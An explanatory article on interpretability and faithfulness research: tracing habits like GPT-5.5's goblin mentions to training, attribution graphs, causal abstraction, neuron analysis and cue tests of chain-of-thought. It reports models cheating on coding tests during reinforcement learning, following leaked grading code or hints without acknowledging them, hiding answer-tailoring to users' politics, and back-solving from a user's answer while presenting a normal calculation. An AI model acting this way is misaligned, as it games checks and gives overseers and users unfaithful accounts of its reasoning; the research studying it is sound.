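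The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one receives the Nerdy reward, and compare how often each mentions goblins. Another pair could test the effect of the reused answers. OpenAI reports no such comparison. It instead removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so even if a successor didn't mention goblins, that wouldn't show which measure had worked. Mentions did drop after OpenAI retired Nerdy in March, but this is weak evidence about training. Based on the shares above, mentions would fall by about two-thirds even if the only change were that users who had chosen Nerdy received ordinary responses.

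Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran controlled experiments on two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, under various system prompts, including the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under the training prompt and other prompts.

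| Goblin training | Mentions under the persona prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Default prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A habit learned only under a persona prompt barely spread to other prompts, but it spread widely once the model had also been trained on it under the default prompt. OpenAI's models could have received similar training if developers reused model answers as training data and paired them with ordinary prompts. This makes the feedback loop a more believable explanation than direct transfer from the Nerdy prompt.

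However, these models learned from examples, not rewards. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a test that it could cheat. The trained model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. The training prompt described an expert programmer, which may be closer to the model's usual character than a playful nerd is. Even so, a rewarded habit can evidently spread without anyone reusing the answers as training examples.

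### English questions, Russian answers

The goblin investigation started with the model's outputs and then went through the training records. A second investigation used the model's activations to get to the records. It looked at why early checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (copies saved partway through training) sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language when the user had written only in English.

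*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examined these conversations with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained to describe an activation in words and rebuild it from the description. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, and they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

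They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations, which had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the coming reply appeared consistently, well before the model wrote anything in it, while other foreign languages were almost absent. This is good evidence that the activations carried information about the particular language, but weaker evidence that the model had formed a view about the user, because a plan to reply in Russian could also put the word "Russian" into the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions often contain false details and are more reliable on recurring themes.

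Because the pattern persisted, the researchers suspected that somebody had translated foreign prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found training data that fitted this description. The prediction could easily have failed, so the match is more convincing than an explanation made up after seeing the data. But they don't report retraining the model without the faulty examples, so they haven't shown how much of the switching those examples caused.

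### Origin and present mechanism

The data fault is compatible with the story about a model that mistakes its users for foreigners. The fault explains how the model came to switch languages, while the story is about what happens in the trained model when it receives an English message and starts to answer in Russian.

The fault gives a reason why the story might be true. Suppose one training example pairs an English translation of a Russian question with its Russian answer, and another does the same with Korean. The model gets each question only in English and has to predict the language of the answer. Any hint of the writer's first language, such as a turn of phrase that survived translation, would help. Training on such examples could therefore lead the model to guess internally where the user comes from.

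As with addition, knowing the training data doesn't show which mechanism the model learned, because the same examples could have taught it something cruder, such as switching languages at random. Evidence about the model's current mechanism doesn't show which data produced it either. A representation of "Russian speaker" could have come from faulty translations or from thousands of genuine conversations with Russians.

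The distinction also matters for repairs. Deleting the faulty examples would help the next model but leave existing checkpoints unchanged. Changing the activations of one checkpoint might stop it from switching, but a new model trained on the same data could learn the same habit. It was too late for OpenAI to undo GPT-5.5's training, so the company added an instruction in Codex telling the model not to mention goblins and various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction was meant to change the model's output, regardless of what had caused the habit.

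### Estimating which examples matter

In both investigations, researchers had something definite to search for, a word in one and a type of faulty example in the other. A habit such as flattery may have no obvious search term. Researchers would then like to know, for each training example, how the model would behave if they had left that example out. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that retraining the model once for each example usually takes too much computation. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining.

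For a training example z and a model output q, the usual estimate is

influence of z on q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

Here g(z) is the gradient for z, which lists how a small change in each of the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) would affect its error on z, and g(q) is the gradient for q. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning z also makes q more likely. The matrix H describes how sharply the training error curves in each direction, and its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the error curves less. A high score means that removing z should make q less likely.

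The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which is rarely true of large networks. H is also far too big to invert for a large model, so researchers approximate it. Estimates for single examples can also miss the effect of a group. If thousands of answers mention goblins, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even though together they produced the habit.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the estimates work in practice by training small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact. They took cases that only the model with the full data got right and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from the removed set. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the best method's top ten came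 from the removed set. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", only 30% did, compared with 100% for an ordinary keyword search. For facts, the best result was 35%.

Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top sentences for the model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Influence scores are therefore useful for finding candidates, but a high score doesn't establish that an example taught the behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed examples or changed their weight.

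Tracing a behaviour to its source is harder still in reinforcement learning, where the goblins seem to have come from. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first through a few examples and then through a bonus reward early in reinforcement learning. Several attribution methods scored more than four times better than chance at locating the responsible training steps. But ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, without reference to "QZXBT", did as well or better in two of three runs. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model was learning anything, and within those steps they did little better than chance at picking out the rewarded answers.

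Nautiyal did make the retraining comparison in an earlier, closely matched set of three runs. Leaving out the answers that had received the bonus reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen other answers didn't reduce it.

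## Testing an account against the model's internal computation

Researchers can test a claim about where a behaviour came from by leaving out training examples. To test a claim about how the trained model produces the behaviour, they intervene on its activations. They first need a description of the computation that is specific enough to base predictions on, and they must know which activations correspond to each step.

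### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph, like the one for 36+59, is meant to provide such a description. Ameisen and colleagues build it from the features of a cross-layer transcoder, the second network that imitates the model's neurons. Each feature takes its input from the activation at one layer and can add to the perceptron's output at that layer and all later ones. Training reduces the difference between the transcoder's output and the original perceptron's, and penalises having many features active at once, so that about a hundred are active at each token.

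The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its perceptrons, and it is a rough approximation of the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best version picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers left out any on which the original was very confident. Small errors in early layers can build up in later ones.

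To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore correct the copy. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's, they add the difference back as an error node, which nobody can interpret. They also record the attention pattern, meaning how much each token position draws on every other, and hold it fixed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The researchers built it to match, so this is not evidence that it works the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected copy to a Taylor approximation, a formula that agrees with a curve near one point and may diverge from it further away.

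Holding the attention pattern fixed makes the direct effects of features on each other simple enough to add up. If feature s has activity a(s), and the connection from s to t has weight w(s, t), then

contribution of s to t = a(s) × w(s, t).

A feature with activity 2, connected to feature t with weight 1.5, contributes 3 to t's input. If another feature contributes −1, the total is 2, and t becomes active when its threshold is below 2. Each arrow in the graph represents one such contribution.

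The graph doesn't show why attention moved information from one position to another. For example, a model given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" completed the acronym with "DAG". The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where attention went.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps the nodes and arrows that contribute most to the answer. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. People then read examples of text that activate each feature, name it, and group features with similar meanings and roles into "supernodes". The diagrams most readers see show only these groups.

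An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) compare the replacement model to a model organism, which biologists study because it is easier to handle than the organism they care about. Conclusions about the replacement model carry over to the original only if the two are alike in the relevant way, and Šekrst and Geld complain that people rarely test this.

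Researchers can test circuit tracing by building a graph for a mechanism they already understand. Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using GPT-2 Small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which calls for a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that make years after the starting year more likely and years before it less likely. Goodfire found features that respond to the larger numbers in a text. But the feature with the most influence on the answer 18 favoured high numbers whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another feature affected the answer only for starting years between 6 and 14. The transcoder that produced these features found relevant parts of the mechanism, but it seems to have divided the comparison differently from the neurons.

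### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed the sentence with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for the word "capital" to activate features that make the output "Austin" more likely. The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use both routes.

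They then intervened on the original model, suppressing groups of features much as in the addition experiments.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | Features for saying a capital weaken, while Texas features barely change |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
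| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a second graph, made for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Swapping them in is a good test because the prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a model that had only memorised "Austin" as the continuation would not be expected to name the capital of California.

The swap shows that California features can lead to "Sacramento" if someone activates them strongly enough, but it doesn't show that Texas features normally lead to "Austin". The suppression results give some evidence for that, because weakening the Dallas features also weakened the Texas features and the features for saying "Austin". For some replacements that were not US states, the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that such places fit less naturally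 into the mechanism.

Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions was guaranteed, because the method holds activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer and features before that layer can only respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore relied most on changes in the model's answer. They also named and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not choose groups to fit the results.

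Šekrst and Geld accept the Dallas case as the best available standard for checking an explanation. The original model produced the answer "Sacramento", so a badly wrong replacement model would probably have predicted effects that failed to appear. Their reservation is that the features the researchers changed belonged to the transcoder rather than to the original model.

Interventions can also test where a step takes place. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both features and activated one for "green", repeating the test at different token positions. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. This supports the claim that the model planned the rhyme there, though they found features for planned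 words in only about half of the poems they examined.

The Dallas and couplet examples come from the set of prompts, about a quarter of those tried, on which the method gave the researchers satisfying insight. Even on those prompts, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A graph that contains no sign of deception is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem this way should change one's opinion of a model's safety only very modestly.

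### Copying activations between prompts

Activation patching is an older, simpler intervention that doesn't need a transcoder. Researchers run the model on one prompt, the source, and save an activation at a chosen layer and position. They then run it on another, the base, replace the activation at the same place with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) relates the technique to work from 2020 in which Vig and colleagues traced gender bias through a model's layers.

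Suppose the source is the Oakland sentence and the base is the Dallas sentence. If copying one activation from the source into the base changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", that activation carries information that affects the answer, but that information could be the state or the capital. By the last layer, the next word is more or less determined, so copying the activation at the final position would produce "Sacramento" whatever the mechanism.

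A different base prompt can help show whether an activation carries "California" or only the answer "Sacramento". Suppose the base prompt asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas, which the model normally answers with "Houston". Inserting the activation should change the answer to "Los Angeles" if it carries "California", but to "Sacramento" if it carries only that answer. To choose a useful prompt, the researcher already needs a definite idea of what the activation represents and how later steps use it.

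### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a network's computation agrees with a simpler account of it. The account is a small program, which researchers call the high-level model, and its variables are the concepts in the explanation. For the Dallas sentence, the program would look up the city's state and then that state's capital, so "state" would be an intermediate variable.

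A map specifies which of the network's activations, or parts of activations, correspond to each variable in the program. According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), the account is faithful if two procedures always give the same result. In the first, researchers change the network and then use the map to read off the variables. In the second, they read off the variables and then make the corresponding change in the program.

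To apply this, researchers usually replace the value of a variable with the value it would have had for a different input. This is an interchange intervention. Call the base input b and the source input s. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, gives a definition that amounts to

network(b, activation taken from s) = program(b, variable taken from s).

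The interchange accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two sides are equal.

Suppose a network adds three numbers and somebody claims that it computes (a + b) + c. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the intermediate sum a + b is 3 and the answer is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), the intermediate sum is 9 and the answer is 15. If we replace the intermediate sum in the base computation with 9, the claimed algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. To test the claim, we copy the activation that supposedly carries a + b from the source run into the base run and check whether the network also gives 12.

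If that activation had nothing to do with the answer, the network would still give 6. If it carried the finished answer, the network would give 15. An output of 12 counts against both possibilities, but it doesn't show that the activation carries a + b. The output would also be 12 if the activation carried b + c (1 + 11) or a + c (10 + 2), because each number in the source is three more than the matching number in the base, so replacing any two of them adds six.

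A less regular source avoids the problem. With (4, 1, 9), the prediction is 8 if the activation carries a + b, 11 if it carries b + c, and 15 if it carries a + c.

### Scoring a set of swaps

A single success could be luck, so researchers use many pairs and compare the score with a baseline. In the invented results below, the base is always (1, 2, 3). The control is another activation of the same size, chosen at random.

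| Source | Imported a + b | Predicted answer | Answer after swapping the chosen activation | Answer after swapping the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| (4, 1, 9) | 5 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| (2, 1, 7) | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (3, 4, 0) | 7 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| (8, 1, 2) | 9 | 12 | 11 | 6 |

The chosen activation matches the program on four swaps out of five, so its interchange accuracy is 80%. The control scores 20% without having any effect at all, because in the third row the imported sum happens to equal the original one. A fairer measure is how much of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score the account covers:

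(80 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 75%.

Leaving out the uninformative third row gives the same figure, three out of four. The baseline matters more when there are few possible answers. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing would match the program about half the time, so an accuracy of 60% would be only a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing.

An overall score also doesn't show the pattern of failures. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes searching for the sets of inputs on which an account succeeds completely, and using the remaining inputs to improve it. If every failure in the toy case involved a number above seven, "it adds a and b first" might be right for small numbers, and the network might handle large ones differently. An accuracy of 80% could also come from an account that is slightly wrong across all inputs, which would need a different correction.

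Even a perfect score has limits. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* points out that the measure compares only the final outputs and ignores the program's other variables and how they are connected. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that interchange tests cover only values that real inputs produce, so passing them is a weaker condition than agreeing under every possible change. This restriction also has an advantage. Setting features to a negative multiple of their normal activity, as in the Dallas experiments, may put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

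### How much freedom should the map have?

In the toy case, we already knew which activation to copy. In a real network, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often search for it with a method called distributed alignment search. They leave the network unchanged and train a linear map that picks out a few directions in the activation. The training favours directions for which swapping only that part of the activation gives the outputs the program predicts.

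Training therefore adjusts the map to make the account succeed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a map that can be as complicated as one likes can match any network perfectly to any algorithm for the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every possible answer has some activation that leads to it.

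The toy case suggests why. Suppose an untrained network receives (4, 5, 6) and produces an activation that no other input produces. An unrestricted map can work like a lookup table, identifying the input from the activation and assigning it the value 9 for a + b. After the swap, the map supplies an activation that makes the network output 12. The account passes the test because the map does the addition, even though the network never does.

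Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the person mentioned only once. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy in untrained language models with random parameters. They also matched the algorithm to very small trained models that couldn't do the task. On another task, comparing pairs of items, non-linear maps scored over 80% in random networks.

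The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, for which the general result doesn't hold, according to Sutter and colleagues. A linear map can rotate an activation and pick out directions, but it cannot work as a lookup table. Suppose a toy network's activation stores a, b and c separately, and somebody claims that the network first finds the larger of a and b and then adds the other two numbers to it. That program always gives the right total, but no fixed direction in the activation gives the larger of two numbers. A linear map would therefore fail, as it should, while an unrestricted map could succeed by making the comparison itself.

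The assumption that networks store their variables in this linear way is harder to justify. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly it was added. If a direction stood for one concept, adding it more strongly should only have increased the same effect. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards their own task but steered towards an unrelated third task when added together.

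Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, so they may tell us little about the directions a model normally uses. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good definition of a natural direction, and that trained vectors usually steer better than simple averages of activations. The experiments don't show that all directions behave like this, but they do mean that a variable may still be present in a non-linear form when a linear map fails, and that a direction tested at one strength may have a different effect at another.

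Researchers also need to test the map on new inputs, such as different numbers, names or wordings, to see whether it holds generally. The search picks the best of an enormous number of possible maps, so the chosen map's score on the training pairs will be too high. The apparent "carry the one" signal in a Llama model failed a test of this kind.

The map must still be restricted when it is tested on new inputs, because a map that has learned to do the addition itself would also work on new numbers. Researchers can also fit the same type of map to an untrained copy of the network. If it scores as well there, the result is not evidence of what training produced. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on, which suggests that the trained networks did acquire some of the relevant structure. But they know of no principled way to weigh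 a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

### Several explanations for the same network

More than one explanation can pass the test even when the map is linear and the inputs are new. For example, a network might store a, b and c separately and add them all in one step. While it processes (1, 2, 3), we can set its value along the a + b direction to 9, the value for (4, 5, 6), and leave the difference between a and b unchanged. The stored values become (4, 5, 3) and the network outputs 12, as the program (a + b) + c predicts. The network passes this test for every pair of inputs. It also passes the corresponding tests for a + (b + c) and (a + c) + b, though it never computes any of the three intermediate sums.

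Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same kind of problem in networks that had learned logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. They kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, and in every case more than one met the usual standards. Different circuits (subsets of the network's parts) could reproduce the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could agree with the same network under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of a network.

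A circuit can have two interpretations. For example, an electronic switch whose output is high only when both inputs are high is an AND gate if "high" means true. If "low" means true, the output is true whenever at least one input is true, so the same switch is an OR gate. We can only choose between these interpretations by looking at what the rest of the machine does with the signal.

The same model can yield a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on how researchers train the second network. Interpretability researchers often treat this as a defect, but Williams and colleagues think it is a problem only if there is one true way to divide a network, and they question whether researchers should expect one. They recommend judging a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention, and they expect different divisions to suit different purposes, such as controlling a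 model's output or detecting deception.

That is a good reply when the explanations predict the same result for every change a researcher might want to make, as the two readings of the switch do. It is less satisfying for the adding network, where the explanations make the same predictions about swaps at the start of the network but different ones about what happens later. A person who believes that the network adds a and b first will expect to find a place where only their sum remains, but the network has no such place.

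A test at a later layer could therefore separate the two accounts. If a network does add a and b first, there may be a layer that contains a + b and c, but no longer a and b separately. Swapping a + b should work there, while swapping b + c should fail because the network can no longer separate b from a. So it helps to specify where each variable should be. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states formally that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents a variable. A stricter version of causal abstraction gives each variable its own, non-overlapping part of the network.

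The experiments by Méloux and colleagues don't show how many explanations would pass such tests in a large language model, because nobody can list all the candidates. Researchers usually test the first explanation they thought of. High interchange accuracy is more convincing when they have also tested plausible rivals with the same type of map and those rivals scored worse.

### Neurons or features

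Researchers must also choose the units of the map. Many turned to features from a second network because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons and so stores each concept across many neurons that it also uses for others. If this idea were wrong, researchers could study the original network directly, without a replacement model.

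*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argued that most neurons can be interpreted individually. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that first made superposition seem necessary. Based on preliminary evidence from the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that about 7% more have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

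Cammarata attributes the earlier failures to weak tools and to design flaws in an old, widely studied image model. On this view, neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things usually started by detecting one thing and then came to detect others related to it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one topic or several. Cammarata says that, for this reason, nobody should rely too heavily on the figure.

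In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more testable evidence from another Qwen model. They had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does, then asked a second model to use the description to predict whether the neuron would become active in a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied to zero, the Qwen model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

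*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", so its effect is consistent even though the topics look unrelated. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

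This shows that a neuron's contribution is usually easy to describe in a given context. It is a weaker answer to the objection that recalling a fact can involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent concepts related to the fact. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. For detecting harmful text, neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

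*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), focuses on the number of neurons involved. The group tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep at every token to prevent its prediction error from rising by more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token.

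Both sides could be right about what they measured. Even if each of 286,000 neurons had a clear description, nobody could follow an explanation of an answer that listed them all. Researchers would still have to use judgment to prune and group neurons, much as they now do with features. Using neurons would remove one source of error, the possibility that a transcoder works differently from the model it imitates.

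The choice of units may not matter much for the Dallas example. *ADAG* (2026), which describes a way to automate the naming and grouping, notes that Arora and colleagues found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by tracing its neurons, without a transcoder. The model again retrieved the state first and then the capital. An explanation that reappears with different units in a different model is unlikely to be a product of the tool that first revealed it.

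## Testing the reasons a model gives for its answers

It is easier to read the reasons a model gives for an answer than to trace its neurons. To check whether those reasons include what produced the answer, researchers need to know at least one cause without asking the model. They usually add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the model mentions it.

### Reasons before and after the answer

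A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The model reads its own text as it continues, so the chain of thought can help produce the answer. For example, a model that writes out a long multiplication may get it right only because it can read its own intermediate results.

A post hoc explanation comes after the answer, so it can't have influenced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's statement about carrying the 1 was one such explanation. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that producing such an explanation is just another run of the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats the two as separate forms of explanation, and adds a third standard, utility, to faithfulness and plausibility. Utility is whether an explanation helps people do something, such as decide whether to rely on a fact-check.

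A chain of thought can come before the answer without affecting it. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on the moment before the reasoning begins. They conclude that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before writing any reasoning. The chain of thought may then be little more than a post hoc explanation, though the model could still change its answer as it writes.

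### The cue test

The basic test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue (also called a hint) that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor prefers it.
3. Measure how much more often the model picks that option when the cue is present.
4. Among the answers that switched to the cued option, count how many come with reasons that mention the cue.

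For an option X, the third step comes to

effect of the cue = P(answer X | cue) − P(answer X | no cue).

If a model picks X 70% of the time with the cue and 20% without it, the cue's effect is 50 percentage points. Subtracting the 20% excludes answers the model would have given anyway.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for chains of thought in 2023, though the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had collected comparable evidence about people in the 1970s. As Young (2026) explains in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues added biases to tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. In some prompts, the positions of the right answers in the worked examples formed a pattern, and in others, an authority figure suggested an answer. The models followed these biases but didn't mention them in their reasoning.

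In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to models trained to reason at length. They used questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with six kinds of cue:

- a user's suggestion
- an answer the model had apparently given earlier
- a black square marking the cued option, as it had marked the answers in the examples
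- an answer in the question's metadata
- leaked grading code
- a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't simply leaving it out to keep their reasoning short. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit the cues more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

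Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment when they answer. A simpler explanation is that final answers leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a person who reads only the answer will usually see no mention of the cue.

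These percentages also depend on which classifier is used. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three automated classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Young argues that faithfulness isn't a single objective quantity.

### Newer models

In its reports on several Claude models released in 2025, Anthropic said that cue tests were no longer informative because the models hardly used the cues any more. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication run largely by an automated research system at Redwood Research, disputes this. It found that all 30 models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed cues, though less often when the cue was wrong. A user's wrong suggestion had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but leaked grading code had a large effect.

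The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow wrong cues and rarely acknowledged doing so, whereas GPT-5 had acknowledged it fairly often. But most of the newest commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, and the summary may leave out a cue that the full reasoning mentioned.

All 30 models acknowledged wrong cues more often than right ones. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, which uses a right cue only on questions the model first got wrong. On a second attempt, the model may find the right answer without the cue. After the replication excluded questions that the model sometimes got right unaided, the median gap fell from 34 to 19 points. The rest may arise because a model that follows a right cue can find good arguments for the answer and has less need to mention the cue. Young cites a more extreme case, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of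 harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

The replication couldn't reproduce the original figures for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because it used a different model as the judge. In one disputed transcript, about a contract for a sale, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported option B with the law of evidence, then added that the question's metadata also gave B, "so that confirms." Claude 3 Opus counted this as using the metadata cue, while Claude Opus 4.8 did not, because the legal argument would have led to B anyway. Both judgments are reasonable, and nobody had tested which was right.

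A model can also mention a cue without saying that it has decided to follow it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) measured whether models state such a decision. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt contains evidence of the user's political views. The evidence was either a direct summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or as the output of a tool the model had apparently called.

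Gema and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without a cue about the user's views. Every model was less likely to state that it was tailoring its answer when the same text came from a tool instead of a user message, and when it had to infer the user's views from raw material. The drop from user messages to tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Eleven of the models also took a separate reading test, and each identified the side implied by the evidence more than 80% of the time, so they could evidently understand the material. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them more likely to disclose the tailoring.

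*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports that cues pointing to wrong answers lowered the accuracy of versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on medical questions by 65 to 74 points. Claude acknowledged the cue in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. A doctor reading the models' reasons would have had little chance of noticing that the answer came from the cue.

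### Working backwards from the user's answer

A cue test shows that a cue changed the answer, but not how. Lindsey and colleagues traced one case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to find the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4.

The model's chain of thought read like an ordinary calculation, in which it gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer of 4. Features for that answer and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated features for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which led the model to write 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

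The researchers then suppressed the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5 in the original model, and its response moved away from 0.8. They also changed the number the user suggested, and each time the chain of thought ended at the new number. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64 instead, its graph showed it taking the square root of 64. Changing the user's suggestion in that problem led to some second-guessing, but the model always reached the right answer.

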